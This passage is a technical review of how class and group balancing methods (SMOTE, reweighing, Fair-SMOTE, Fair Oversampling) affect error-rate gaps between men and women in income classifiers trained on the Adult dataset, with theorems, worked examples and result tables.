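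By contrast, adding women of all incomes, as group balancing does, raises the predicted odds of high income only for attributes where women are more likely than men to be high earners. Ma and colleagues point out that a lower base rate of high income among women makes this condition less likely to hold. Women in Adult have a lower base rate, so the researchers' theorem on group size offers little support for group balancing on this dataset.

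### When full balancing narrows the gap

The main theorem is about making all four cells the same size. Ma and colleagues split this into equalizing the base rates, then the group sizes, then the classes, and add up the effects on the log odds. They prove that

reduction in the gap ≥ [κc / (s(1 − s))] × h − C√ε,

h = ln(1 + (OR − 1)(s + κ)) + c′(a − ½) + ln(1/ρ).

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Adult |
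|---|---|---|
| s | Women's share of all high earners | 0.151 |
| κ | How far women's share of high earners near the decision boundary exceeds s | Unknown |
| c | Minimum density of high earners just below the boundary, per unit of log odds | Unknown |
| OR | Men's odds of high income divided by women's | 3.56 |
| a | Men's share of the data once base rates are equal | 0.61 |
| c′ | Minimum effect of adding women on the log odds near the boundary | Unknown |
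| ρ | Men's odds of high income | 0.436 |
| ε | Error of the generator that makes the synthetic records | Depends on the method |
| C | A constant that grows with the share of people close to the balanced model's boundary | At least 11.3 |

On Adult, the term for equalizing base rates adds at least 0.33 to h, and the term for equalizing classes adds 0.83. If κ and c were both 0.1, a perfect generator would guarantee a reduction of about 10 points.

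Adult meets the three conditions of the theorem that are easy to check: men have the higher base rate, that rate is at most 50 percent, and a exceeds one half.

The remaining three conditions concern the attributes. First, throughout a band below the decision boundary, women must make up a larger share of high earners than they do overall. On Adult, this band covers everyone to whom the original model gives a probability of high income between 7 and 50 percent. Second, within the band, a woman must be more likely to be a high earner than a man with the same attributes once base rates are equal. Third, after balancing, the model must still identify at least as large a share of high-earning men as of high-earning women.

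Adult's relationship column violates the condition on women's share. Almost nobody recorded as a "husband" is a woman, so among husbands in the band, women's share of high earners is close to zero, while the condition requires more than 15 percent. Dropping the column removes the most obvious violation, but an occupation in which nearly all high earners are men would also violate the condition. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that balancing narrows the gap on Adult, though it still may, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

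By a further theorem, a model trained on the balanced data has an error rate at most 2ε above the lowest possible on a population with four equal cells. On the real population, where low earners are the majority, the original model may be more accurate.

### The cost of imperfect synthetic records

Ma and colleagues measure a generator's error in each cell by total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1 and is the largest difference between the probabilities that the real and synthetic distributions assign to the same set of records. They then weight each cell's error by the number of synthetic records in the cell divided by the size of the whole balanced dataset. On Adult the weights would be 0.09 for low-earning women, 0.14 for high-earning men and 0.23 for high-earning women. High-earning women would therefore carry half the total weight, although the generator has the fewest real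 examples to learn from in that cell.

C is at least 8√2 (about 11.3) by definition, so the theorem can guarantee part of a 10-point reduction only when the error ε is below about 0.0001. A generator fitted to 1,769 women is unlikely to be that accurate. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining what drives the gap than for predicting its size.

There is no guarantee for SMOTE. Its synthetic records all lie on line segments between real ones, and those segments have probability zero under a continuous distribution, so the distance can be as large as 1. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this and present their SMOTE results only as empirical evidence. Sakho and colleagues prove that SMOTE reproduces the right distribution in large samples, but their result averages over all the samples one might have drawn, so it does not provide the missing guarantee.

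*Theoretical Convergence of SMOTE-Generated Samples* (2026) recommends using a single neighbour in SMOTE because the synthetic records then approach the real distribution faster, but Sakho and colleagues warn that using too few produces near copies of real records. Ma and colleagues note that adding perfect synthetic records has the same effect on the average make-up of the training data as giving the real records extra weight. SMOTE can therefore improve on weighting only by filling in sparsely populated regions of the data.

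### Choosing how much to add

A gap can remain after the cells are made equal in size, because high-earning men and women still differ. If the balanced model predicts high income for 80 percent of high-earning men and 70 percent of high-earning women, the remaining gap is 10 points. Ma and colleagues prove that with more data and better generators, the trained model's gap approaches this remaining gap, not zero. The error of their method shrinks roughly as 1/√n, and they show that no method can do better in general.

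They therefore propose a search for the best amounts, called Accuracy-Constrained Adaptive Synthetic Augmentation (ACASA):

1. Start with no synthetic records. Measure the gap and the error rate by cross-validation, which means training on part of the data and testing on real records from the rest, in rotation.
2. Try changing the number of synthetic records in one cell at a time, up or down.
3. Discard any change that pushes the error rate more than a set amount above that of the original model.
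4. Of the remaining changes, keep the one with the smallest gap, provided it improves on the current gap by a minimum amount. Then repeat.
5. When no single change qualifies, try nearby combinations. Stop if none of those qualifies either.
6. Generate the chosen numbers of records from the full training data and train the final model.

The paper proves that the chosen amounts approach the best ones as the data grow, but the proof assumes a unique best allocation with a curved minimum around it. The paper explains that this assumption fails with a perfect generator, because enlarging all four cells by the same factor leaves the mix unchanged. It also gives a bound on the gap itself that does not require uniqueness.

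### Experiments with simulated groups and COMPAS

Ma and colleagues simulated two groups with 15 attributes. The training data had 2,000 positives and 3,000 negatives in group A, and 1,000 positives and 3,000 negatives in group B. They trained logistic regressions and tested them on 5,000 new records from each cell. The search could raise the error rate by at most 1 point. ADASYN is a variant of SMOTE that concentrates on the border between the classes. The averages over 200 runs were:

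| Training data | Gap in true positive rates | Accuracy | Area under ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.280 | 61.9% | 0.771 |
| Equal cells, by weighting | 0.236 | 73.5% | 0.792 |
| Equal cells, by SMOTE | 0.214 | 75.6% | 0.813 |
| Equal cells, by ADASYN | 0.206 | 75.8% | 0.816 |
| ACASA, by weighting | 0.167 | 73.1% | 0.806 |
| ACASA, by SMOTE | 0.145 | 75.3% | 0.821 |
| ACASA, by ADASYN | 0.153 | 75.2% | 0.821 |

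Making the cells equal in size removed about a quarter of the gap, while searching for better amounts removed up to half. The amounts mattered more than the kind of record, since weighting with well-chosen amounts produced a smaller gap than SMOTE with equal cells. The accuracy comparison favors every other method over the original model, because the test set has equal cells and the original training data did not.

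The better ranking of positives above negatives is consistent with the earlier result that changing class proportions can't improve ranking, because that result assumes an ideal model. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (Ma, Lyu and Zhang, 2026) shows that when a model is too simple for the data, adding records can correct some of its ranking errors. A logistic regression is too simple for these simulated groups, whose attributes include heavy-tailed mixtures.

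In another simulation, Ma, Zhang and Zhang gave each group 3,000 records and reduced group B's positives from 1,500 to 30. The original model's gap grew at first. It shrank when group B had very few positives because the model was by then missing positives in both groups, so a small gap can be a sign of a poor model.

Ma and colleagues used the COMPAS criminal-justice data to predict reoffending within two years from six attributes, and compared men with women over 100 random splits. Training on equal cells narrowed the gap, and the search narrowed it further, mostly with its first change. When they then chose separate thresholds for men and women, the models trained on equal cells sometimes predicted worse than the original model. They did not test their method on Adult.

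### What to expect on Adult

Both papers support adding high-earning women. Equalizing base rates takes about 4,520 of them, while equalizing all four cells takes 42,086 records across three of the cells. In the bell-curve population described earlier, where the sexes differ only in base rate, the smaller addition already closes both gaps, giving both sexes a true positive rate of 72 percent and a false positive rate of 8 percent. With equal cells, the rates are 84 and 16 percent. Also equalizing the classes therefore mostly trades missed high earners for false positives.

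On the real data, either addition should raise women's true positive rate more than men's, but neither is likely to make the two rates equal. The gap could even reverse when the cells are equal in size, because a model that can infer sex then applies a much lower threshold to women than to men and may correctly classify a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men.

Class balancing alone has a less certain effect. It lowers the threshold to 0.24 for everyone, so it narrows the gap only if a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men had an original probability between 0.24 and 0.50. Group balancing may widen the gap if the model has no sex column.

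## Experiments that balance only the classes or only the groups

When researchers balance Adult's income classes, their models find more high earners but also misclassify many more low earners, most of them men, as high earners. Changing only the numbers of men and women in the training data has had much smaller effects, although the researchers who tried it measured different things.

### Class balancing with three learners

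Chakraborty, Majumder and Menzies (2021), in *Bias in Machine Learning Software*, applied SMOTE to Adult and trained three kinds of model. Besides logistic regression they used random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and support vector machines, which look for the boundary that separates the classes by the widest margin. They dropped incomplete rows, turned numeric attributes into categories (for example, age into under 25 and 25 or over) and left the test data unbalanced. The figures are medians over ten rounds of cross-validation. Each cell shows the value before and after SMOTE:

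| Learner | Recall | False positive rate | True positive gap by sex | True positive gap by race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.42 → 0.70 | 0.07 → 0.25 | 0.24 → 0.37 | 0.15 → 0.19 |
| Random forest | 0.51 → 0.61 | 0.06 → 0.07 | 0.17 → 0.16 | 0.16 → 0.12 |
| Support vector machine | 0.35 → 0.71 | 0.04 → 0.19 | 0.24 → 0.52 | 0.11 → 0.12 |

(Recall and false positive rates come from the runs that compared the sexes. The racial comparison is between white people and everyone else.)

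Chakraborty and colleagues concluded that SMOTE "consistently increases bias scores", but with their random forests, all four scores fell by 0.01 for sex. For race, three fell and one stayed the same.

The random forest's gap probably stayed the same because SMOTE hardly changed its predictions. Its false positive rate rose by one percentage point, compared with 18 points for logistic regression. Liu's calibration results for tree-based models on Adult, described earlier, are consistent with this explanation. A forest can isolate synthetic records in small regions, whereas logistic regression has to fit one set of coefficients to real and synthetic records together. Because SMOTE had so little effect on the forest, the unchanged gap is weak evidence that class balancing is harmless.

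With logistic regression, the choice of balancing method made little difference. Chakraborty and colleagues also tried random undersampling, random copying and K-means SMOTE, which groups similar records into clusters before interpolating. The gap in true positive rate between men and women was 0.36 with undersampling, 0.34 with copying and 0.35 with K-means SMOTE, close to SMOTE's 0.37, and the false positive rate was 0.23 or 0.24 each time. Undersampling and copying create no synthetic records, so the likely cause is the lower effective threshold that all four methods share.

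Chakraborty and colleagues gave a different explanation, that these methods worsen the imbalance between men and women because they ignore sex. Class balancing does reduce women's share of the records, but that change alone would not affect the predictions of an ideal model that uses sex as an input.

### Fairness figures that do not fit together

The fairness columns in these results are not arithmetically compatible. Doubling the average odds difference and subtracting the true positive gap gives the false positive gap. Combining both gaps with the reported recall, the reported false positive rate and Adult's cell counts then gives the statistical parity difference. Positive values mean that men have the higher rate:

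| Training data and learner | Average odds difference, reported | True positive gap, reported | False positive gap, implied | Statistical parity difference, implied | Statistical parity difference, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, logistic regression | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| SMOTE, logistic regression | 0.17 | 0.37 | −0.03 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Undersampling, logistic regression | 0.09 | 0.36 | −0.18 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
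| SMOTE, support vector machine | 0.11 | 0.52 | −0.30 | −0.07 | 0.42 |

In the last row, the reported average odds difference implies that the model wrongly predicts a high income for 37 percent of low-earning women and only 7 percent of low-earning men. It would then predict a high income for a larger share of women than of men overall, yet the reported statistical parity difference is 42 points in men's favor. Taking absolute values before averaging doesn't explain the discrepancy, because the average of two absolute gaps can't be less than half of either one, and 0.11 is less than half of 0.52. Medians calculated separately for each column need not match exactly, but a 49-point discrepancy is unlikely.

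Before SMOTE, the support vector machine's recall is 0.35 in both the comparison by sex and the comparison by race. After SMOTE, it is 0.71 in the comparison by sex and 0.58 in the comparison by race. This difference is another oddity in the model's results, because SMOTE uses neither attribute.

These checks can't show which column is wrong. A lower threshold should raise both recall and false positives, so those increases are credible. The finding that the true positive gap widened from 0.24 to 0.37 needs support from another experiment.

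### Low-earning men receive most of the false positives

Dablain and colleagues also compared SMOTE with the original data, using five-fold cross-validation. Their figures for Adult do fit together, to within rounding:

| Learner and training data | True positive gap | False positive gap | Average odds difference | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, original | 0.319 | 0.073 | 0.196 | 0.677 |
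| Logistic regression, SMOTE | 0.270 | 0.378 | 0.324 | 0.760 |
| Support vector machine, original | 0.311 | 0.067 | 0.189 | 0.705 |
| Support vector machine, SMOTE | 0.326 | 0.293 | 0.309 | 0.804 |

The average odds difference rose by about 12 or 13 points with both learners, mainly because the false positive gap widened. With logistic regression, that gap grew by 30 points while the true positive gap narrowed by 5. With the support vector machine, false positives account for about 11 points of the 12-point increase.

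Men have higher true and false positive rates than women in all four rows. The women's false positive rate can't be below zero, so after SMOTE the logistic regression must have predicted a high income for at least 38 percent of low-earning men. In the full dataset, that would be about 8,600 men, nearly as many as the 9,918 who were high earners.

In the loan example, these men receive credit that the bank would have refused had it known their incomes. Low-earning women receive such loans far less often. This difference favors the men only if a loan is good for someone who may struggle to repay it.

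SMOTE made the logistic regression much less fair as measured by the average odds difference, but slightly fairer as measured by the equal opportunity difference, because the latter leaves out low earners.

Iosifidis and Ntoutsi (2019), in *AdaFair*, tested a related method, SMOTEBoost, to find out whether correcting class imbalance alone would also solve the fairness problem. SMOTEBoost is a variant of AdaBoost, which trains a series of very simple classifiers, each with more weight on the records that the earlier ones got wrong. SMOTEBoost also adds synthetic positives in every round. On Adult, it had the best balanced accuracy of the five methods compared, but it and ordinary AdaBoost had the largest violations of equalized odds, measured as the sum of the two absolute gaps.

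They gave exact figures for KDD Census-Income, the related census dataset in which only 6 percent of people are high earners. The violation was 28 points with AdaBoost and 36 with SMOTEBoost. The false positive rate rose by about 4 points for men and 2 for women, so most of the 8-point increase must have come from the true positive rates. This differs from what Dablain and colleagues found on Adult.

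### When class balancing widens the true positive gap

Class balancing can move the true positive gap either way, depending partly on how well the model separates high earners from low earners. In the bell-curve population described earlier, the centres of the two income classes were two standard deviations apart. Moving them closer together, to one standard deviation, makes the attributes less informative. An ideal model that knows each person's sex would then have these gaps:

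| Distance between classes | True positive gap, original | True positive gap, classes balanced | False positive gap, original | False positive gap, classes balanced | Balanced accuracy, classes balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations | 24 points | 18 points | 6 points | 13 points | 85% |
| One standard deviation | 32 points | 47 points | 9 points | 36 points | 72% |

With less informative attributes, the model relies more on each sex's base rate. A model given only each person's sex would predict a low income for everyone before balancing. After balancing, it would predict a high income for every man and no woman, because the class-balanced threshold of 0.24 lies between the women's base rate and the men's.

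This may explain part of the disagreement between the two experiments with logistic regression. After SMOTE, Chakraborty and colleagues' model had a balanced accuracy of about 0.73, close to the 72 percent in the table, and its true positive gap widened. Reducing age and other numbers to a few categories may have weakened this model. Dablain and colleagues' model reached 0.76, and its gap narrowed. The explanation fits only roughly, since their support vector machine reached 0.80 and its gap widened slightly.

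In their 2026 review, Intharah and colleagues concluded that it was still unclear whether oversampling helps or harms fairness across demographic groups. The comparative studies they found were all in health care. All but one reported smaller disparities after oversampling, and the other found mixed effects.

### How much of a gap comes from too little data

Unlike adding high earners, adding women of all incomes doesn't lower the threshold for anyone. More real records of women could still help a model learn which attributes go with high income among women. Whether that narrows the gap depends on how much of the gap comes from having too few such records.

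In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018), Chen, Johansson and Sontag answered this by splitting each group's error rate into three parts. Each set of attributes has a best possible prediction. It also has a main prediction, which is the one that most models of the same kind make when trained on many different samples from one population.

- **Noise** is the error rate of the best possible prediction. It remains because people with the same attributes can have different incomes.
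- **Bias** is 1 if the main prediction differs from the best one, and 0 otherwise.
- **Variance** is the share of trained models that disagree with the main prediction.

Suppose that 60 percent of women with certain attributes are high earners, but only 30 of 100 trained models predict a high income for them. The best prediction is "high" and the main prediction is "low", so the bias is 1. The variance is 0.3, and it is subtracted because the models that disagree with the majority make the best prediction. The noise is 0.4, and its weight is twice the share of models that make the best prediction, minus one. This weight is 2 × 0.3 − 1 = −0.4, so the noise contributes −0.16. The total is 1 − 0.3 − 0.16 = 0.54. Calculating the error directly also gives 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54.

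After averaging over everyone in a group,

gap in error rates = |difference in noise + difference in bias + difference in variance|.

Chen and colleagues proved that this also holds for false positive and false negative rates, with the noise term defined for the relevant class. More records reduce variance, a more flexible model can reduce bias, and only new attributes reduce noise. If the noise differs between men and women, no model can be expected to close the gap unless it has new attributes or departs from the best possible predictions.

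The remedy for variance requires new people, not copies of the women already in Adult, and SMOTE adds only what interpolation can supply.

### More records on Adult

Chen and colleagues trained a random forest on Adult without the sex column. It missed 38.8 percent of high-earning men (margin of error 2.6 points) and 44.8 percent of high-earning women (margin of error 6.4 points), a gap of 6 points. The false positive rates were 11.1 percent for men and 3.3 percent for women.

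A gap of 6 points is much smaller than the 31 or 32 points that Dablain and colleagues started from. The type of learner can't be the only reason for the difference, because Chen and colleagues reported similar results with logistic regression and single decision trees. Differences in how the researchers prepared the data, such as removing the sex column, may also have contributed.

Chen and colleagues then varied the size of the training set, keeping its natural mix of men and women. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 records reduced the gap in missed high earners by 40 percent. They fitted curves to these results and estimated that unlimited data would reduce this gap to about 4 points but leave the gap in false positives at about 8. On Adult, a shortage of records therefore explains part of the gap in missed high earners but almost none of the gap in false positives.

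The rest must come from bias or noise. A nearest-neighbour method put the lowest achievable error rate between 10 and 19 percent for men and between 4 and 7 percent for women. The difference largely reflects women's lower base rate and doesn't explain why the model misses a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men. That gap was wider among executives and managers, where the model missed 41.2 percent of high-earning women and 15.7 percent of high-earning men, than in all other occupations, where it missed 54.3 and 46.1 percent. Chen and colleagues suggested that Adult's attributes may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and that dividing managerial jobs more finely could help.

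In preliminary tests, they also trained separate models for men and women. Error rates rose for both groups because each model had fewer records to learn from. Men's records therefore help predict women's incomes, which is a reason not to balance the groups by deleting men's records.

None of these experiments tested the effect of increasing only the number of women. Chen and colleagues examined this for a different task, predicting the ratings in book reviews. They estimated that sampling more books by writers of the less represented gender could eliminate the gap.

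### Changing the share of women

In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) varied the share of women in Adult training sets in steps from 0 to 100 percent. They kept each training set at 10,771 records, the number of women in the training split supplied with the dataset. At each step they trained random forests on ten random samples, leaving out the sex column and the "husband" and "wife" values. They then calculated the error rate for a population that is half women.

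That error rate changed little across the middle of the range, such as when women made up a third of the records rather than half, but it mattered that both sexes were present. Rolf and colleagues also gave extra weight to whichever sex had fewer records in the sample than in the population, which had little effect. Weighting records is much the same as copying them, so this was their closest test of ordinary group balancing on Adult.

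They summarized the results with a formula for each group's error rate:

error ≈ a × (records from the group)^(−p) + b × (all records)^(−q) + c

| | a | p | b | q | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.078 | 0.018 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Men | 0.066 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.16 |

(In the paper, a and b are the squares of the fitted parameters. But squaring the printed values would put women's error rate below 1 percent, so the table treats them as already squared.)

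According to this formula, raising the number of women from 1,000 to 10,000 without changing the total would reduce women's error rate by 0.3 percentage points. Raising the total from 1,000 to 10,000 without adding women would reduce it by 0.5 points. The estimates are uncertain, particularly those for women, and Rolf and colleagues warned against relying on exact values. But they found that once a group had at least 50 records, the total number of records mattered more than the number from that group, both with and without the sex-related columns.

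The experiment can't rule out an effect on high-earning women, because it measured only overall error. High earners make up 10.9 percent of the women, so correctly identifying 20 percentage points more of them would lower women's error rate by only 2.2 points if nothing else changed. Changing the mix of sexes also changed the mix of classes. High earners make up 30.6 percent of a training set with no women, about 21 percent of one that is half women and 10.9 percent of one with only women. Without a sex column, the models therefore became less likely to predict a high income as the share of women rose.

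Rolf and colleagues also derived the group shares that minimize overall error when the groups' errors follow this formula with equal exponents p. Each group's best share is proportional to

(share of the population × a)^(1/(p + 1)).

If women are a third of the population, p = 0.5 and a is the same for both sexes, the best share of women is 39 percent. The formula therefore gives the smaller group more than its share of the population, but in this case less than half. Adult doesn't meet the formula's conditions, because the fitted exponents for men and women are far apart.

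### When a group's share matters

A simulation by Ma and colleagues (2026) isolates group size better than Adult can. It kept the two classes equally large in both groups while reducing group B from 3,000 of 6,000 training records to 60. Because the classes were already equal, making all four cells the same size amounted to balancing the groups. In the simulation, balancing with SMOTE or ADASYN narrowed the true positive gap substantially, while weighting generally narrowed it less. Interpolating between records can apparently help a very small group in a way that weighting can't. Women are much less scarce in Adult, and their base rate differs from men's, so the benefit there could be much smaller.

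Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, asked why only some groups benefit from a larger share of the training data. They further trained models already trained on images or text, using datasets of a fixed size and varying a group's share from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. A chest X-ray model performed equally well on older patients whether or not the further training included any, but a skin-lesion model was almost 10 percent less accurate on images from one source when the further training included none of them.

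These differences in sensitivity correlated with how far apart the model's internal representations of the groups were. Alloula and colleagues proved a limited version of this relationship. If two groups have nearly the same distribution of representations within each class, then retraining only the model's last layer on a different mix of the groups changes its accuracy on both by similar amounts. Three common explanations failed to predict the differences: that a group was rare in the original training data, that the model initially performed badly on it, or that its classes were imbalanced.

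They did not test tabular datasets such as Adult, but one of Rolf and colleagues' results fits this account. When Rolf's team put the sex, "husband" and "wife" columns back into Adult, which makes men and women easy to tell apart, performance generally fell more when one sex was nearly absent from the training data. A model that can treat women separately has to learn part of its rule from women alone, so it has too few examples when women are a very small share of the data.

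## Experiments that balance groups and outcomes together

Balancing income and sex together usually shrinks the gaps in error rates between men and women on Adult to a few percentage points. Researchers may weight, copy, delete or synthesize records, but all of these methods give men and women the same share of high earners in the training data. The methods differ mainly in how large that share is, which affects how many people the model predicts to be high earners.

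### Reweighing and preferential sampling

Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders designed reweighing to make income and sex statistically independent in the training data without adding or removing anyone. The researcher first works out how many records each cell would contain under independence. Heidarpour Shahrezaei, Loughran and Mc Daid, in *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias Through Sampling*, give the formula, which for high-earning women is

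expected size = (all high earners × all women) / all records.

On the full Adult table this is 11,687 × 16,192 / 48,842 = 3,874. Each record's weight is the expected size of its cell divided by the actual size:

| Cell | Actual size | Expected size | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-earning men | 9,918 | 7,813 | 0.79 |
| High-earning women | 1,769 | 3,874 | 2.19 |
| Low-earning men | 22,732 | 24,837 | 1.09 |
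| Low-earning women | 14,423 | 12,318 | 0.85 |

Reweighing makes an error on a high-earning woman count 2.19 times as much during training as it does in the original data. It is the same operation as the joint balancing at the original shares described earlier.

Preferential sampling, also by Kamiran and Calders, reaches the same four sizes by copying and deleting records:

1. Train a preliminary model on the original data and rank the people in each cell by their predicted probability of a high income.
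2. Add 2,105 copies of high-earning women and 2,105 copies of low-earning men, giving priority to people near the decision boundary.
3. Delete 2,105 high-earning men and 2,105 low-earning women, again giving priority to those near the boundary.

Records near the decision boundary have the most influence on its position. Preferential sampling can therefore change predictions more than reweighing does, even though the cell sizes are identical.

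### Fair-SMOTE

Chakraborty and colleagues proposed Fair-SMOTE after finding that plain SMOTE widened the gaps on Adult with two of their three learners. It balances the cells and then deletes some of the records:

1. Divide the training data into four cells by sex and income.
2. Pick a random record from a cell that is too small, and find its two nearest neighbours in the same cell.
3. Build a new record column by column. A category comes from one of the three records. A number usually changes by 0.8 times the difference between the two neighbours, and otherwise stays as it was in the starting record.
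4. Repeat until every cell is as large as the largest, which is 22,732 records on the full table.
5. Train a logistic regression and predict everyone's income. Switch each person's recorded sex, predict again, and delete every record whose prediction changes.
6. Train the final model on the remaining records.

Before the deletion, 20,963 of the 22,732 high-earning women (92 percent) are synthetic, compared with 56 percent of high-earning men. The model therefore learns about high-earning women mostly from synthetic variations on real records, about 12 for each real woman.

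Chakraborty and colleagues argue that their procedure preserves associations between attributes because it changes every attribute by the same amount. But their pseudocode makes a separate random choice for each column, so a record's categories can contradict one another, as with SMOTE-NC.

### Fair Oversampling

Fair Oversampling, the method of Dablain and colleagues, is a form of cell balancing. Women need slightly fewer added records than men, so the method oversamples them first, using SMOTE to interpolate only between high-earning women. For the men, it starts each synthetic record from a high-earning man, but the neighbour can be any high earner, including a woman.

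Dablain and colleagues report that this mixing reduced bias, which they attribute to its blurring the difference between high-earning men and women. But their printed pseudocode searches for the men's neighbours only among men.

The table compares the resulting cell sizes, including those from Zhou and colleagues' method, which adds only high-earning women. The last column gives the equivalent thresholds for an ideal model, as explained earlier.

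| Method | High-earning men | High-earning women | Low-earning men | Low-earning women | Thresholds, men and women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,918 | 1,769 | 22,732 | 14,423 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Reweighing | 7,813 | 3,874 | 24,837 | 12,318 | 0.58, 0.28 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 9,918 | 6,293 | 22,732 | 14,423 | 0.50, 0.22 |
| Fair Oversampling | 22,732 | 14,423 | 22,732 | 14,423 | 0.30, 0.11 |
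| Fair-SMOTE, before deletion | 22,732 | 22,732 | 22,732 | 22,732 | 0.30, 0.11 |

Every method in the table raises women's odds of a high income 3.56 times as much as men's, because this makes the base rates equal. The methods should therefore have similar effects on the gaps. Fair Oversampling and Fair-SMOTE also raise everyone's odds, so they should find more high earners and produce more false positives.

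### Results for men and women

Chakraborty and colleagues tested Fair-SMOTE in the same way as plain SMOTE. Each cell shows the value for the original data and for Fair-SMOTE:

| Learner | True positive gap | Average odds difference | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.24 → 0.02 | 0.12 → 0.01 | 0.42 → 0.71 | 0.07 → 0.25 | 0.83 → 0.73 |
| Random forest | 0.17 → 0.04 | 0.09 → 0.03 | 0.51 → 0.69 | 0.06 → 0.20 | 0.83 → 0.78 |
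| Support vector machine | 0.24 → 0.02 | 0.10 → 0.02 | 0.35 → 0.73 | 0.04 → 0.23 | 0.82 → 0.76 |

With logistic regression, plain SMOTE had almost the same recall and false positive rate as Fair-SMOTE, but its true positive gap was 0.37. Balancing the classes thus caused the loss of accuracy, and balancing them separately for men and women did not increase that loss.

Chakraborty and colleagues report a statistical parity difference of 0.03 for logistic regression, but the error rates in the table and Adult's base rates imply about 0.09, so the reported figure is unreliable.

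When the data was balanced by race instead of sex, the gap in true positive rates between white people and everyone else fell from 0.11–0.16 to 0.01–0.03.

Dablain and colleagues compared reweighing with Fair Oversampling, using the same five-fold cross-validation as for plain SMOTE:

| Learner and training data | True positive gap | False positive gap | Average odds difference | Balanced accuracy |
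|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, original | 0.319 | 0.073 | 0.196 | 0.677 |
| Logistic regression, reweighing | 0.017 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.694 |
| Logistic regression, Fair Oversampling | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.735 |
| Support vector machine, original | 0.311 | 0.067 | 0.189 | 0.705 |
| Support vector machine, reweighing | 0.010 | 0.117 | 0.063 | 0.767 |
| Support vector machine, Fair Oversampling | 0.060 | 0.025 | 0.021 | 0.794 |

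The results for logistic regression fit the thresholds well. Both methods nearly close the gaps, and Fair Oversampling has the higher balanced accuracy because it also balances the classes. Plain SMOTE's balanced accuracy is higher than Fair Oversampling's by 2 points with logistic regression and 1 point with the support vector machine.

The support vector machine fits this pattern less well, since reweighing left it with a false positive gap of 12 points. It does not estimate probabilities, so there is less reason to expect it to follow the thresholds. With Fair Oversampling, its two gaps mostly have opposite signs and partly cancel when averaged. Dablain and colleagues also averaged the absolute values of the gaps and got 0.042, twice the average odds difference in the table.

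They also used Fair Oversampling to prepare data for learners that have their own fairness goal. For example, exponentiated gradient reduction trains a series of weighted models under a limit on unfairness. Its balanced accuracy rose from 0.668 to 0.739, while the average odds difference stayed at about 0.01. Adversarial debiasing trains a model so that a second model cannot infer a person's sex from its predictions. Its balanced accuracy rose from 0.747 to 0.813, but the true positive gap also rose, from 0.053 to 0.110.

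### What equal class weights guarantee

Mathematically, the average odds difference should be small when the classes are equal within each sex. *FairBalance* (Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies, 2021) balances the classes with weights instead of synthetic records. In Adult, high-earning women would have the same total weight as low-earning women, and likewise for men.

Suppose that a logistic regression includes a column for sex. When it fits the training data as well as it can, the weighted total of its predicted probabilities for women equals the weighted number of high-earning women, and the same is true of men. With the weights just described, it follows that for each sex

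average probability for high earners + average probability for low earners = 1.

Yu and colleagues treat these two averages as smoothed versions of the true and false positive rates. Since the sum of the averages is the same for men and women, the smoothed average odds difference on the training data is zero.

This guarantee is weaker than equal error rates because gaps in opposite directions cancel out, and it does not apply to yes-or-no predictions or to new people. However, Yu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, equalized odds requires equal class proportions across groups.

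On eight datasets, they found that their weights brought models closer to equalized odds than Fair-SMOTE did, so synthetic records seem to contribute little to the improvement.

### Balancing or deleting

Fair-SMOTE's final gaps could come from balancing the cells or from deleting records. Chakraborty and colleagues describe the deleted records as having biased labels. In the original Adult data, 11 percent of rows fail their test when they switch the recorded sex, and 3 percent fail when they switch the recorded race.

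However, the test compares two predictions without using the label. The predictions differ when a person is close enough to the threshold for the model's use of sex to decide the outcome. A high-earning woman can fail the test even though her recorded income is correct. The test can also miss indirect uses of sex, because switching a husband's sex to female leaves "husband" in the relationship column.

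In *Evaluating the Impact of Situation Testing on SMOTE-Based Sampling Techniques*, Heidarpour Shahrezaei, Mc Daid and Loughran first tested the deletion alone, removing records from the original data without balancing it. They used ten datasets, including Adult, with five learners and 50 repetitions. The true positive gap improved in 37 of 75 comparisons, worsened in 4 and did not change significantly in 34. Balanced accuracy worsened in 35 and improved in 2.

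Deletion generally brought no further gain in fairness once all the cells were equal. Among 14 methods ranked by true positive gap, equal cells without deletion came fifth, while the full Fair-SMOTE procedure came eighth. Deletion was more useful after balancing to the expected sizes that reweighing uses. That combination ranked first, but the same balancing without deletion ranked second. The ranks do not show how large the differences were.

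With logistic regression and Adult balanced by both sex and race, only 2 percent of records failed the test, compared with 12 percent in the original data. A likely explanation is that sex and race no longer predict income once every group has equal numbers of high and low earners, so the model gives those columns little weight and the test removes few records.

Fair Oversampling supports the same conclusion, since Dablain and colleagues deleted no records and still reduced the gap in true positive rates to 1.5 points with logistic regression. By contrast, Chakraborty and colleagues' earlier method, Fairway, combines deletion with a search for better model settings and does not balance the cells. On Adult it cut the gap by sex from 0.24 to 0.03, but recall fell from 0.42 to 0.25, so the model missed three quarters of high earners.

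### Training on wrong labels

Zhou and colleagues tested whether adding high-earning women could undo errors that they had put into the data themselves. They randomly chose 10, 30 or 50 percent of the high-earning women in the training data and relabelled them as low earners. They then added synthetic high-earning women until the base rates matched, using a variant of SMOTE that favours sparsely populated regions. The results for logistic regression, averaged over ten runs, were:

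| Share of labels flipped | True positive gap | Average odds difference | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.392 → 0.012 | 0.337 → 0.009 | 0.747 → 0.729 |
| 30% | 0.533 → 0.022 | 0.470 → 0.016 | 0.739 → 0.720 |
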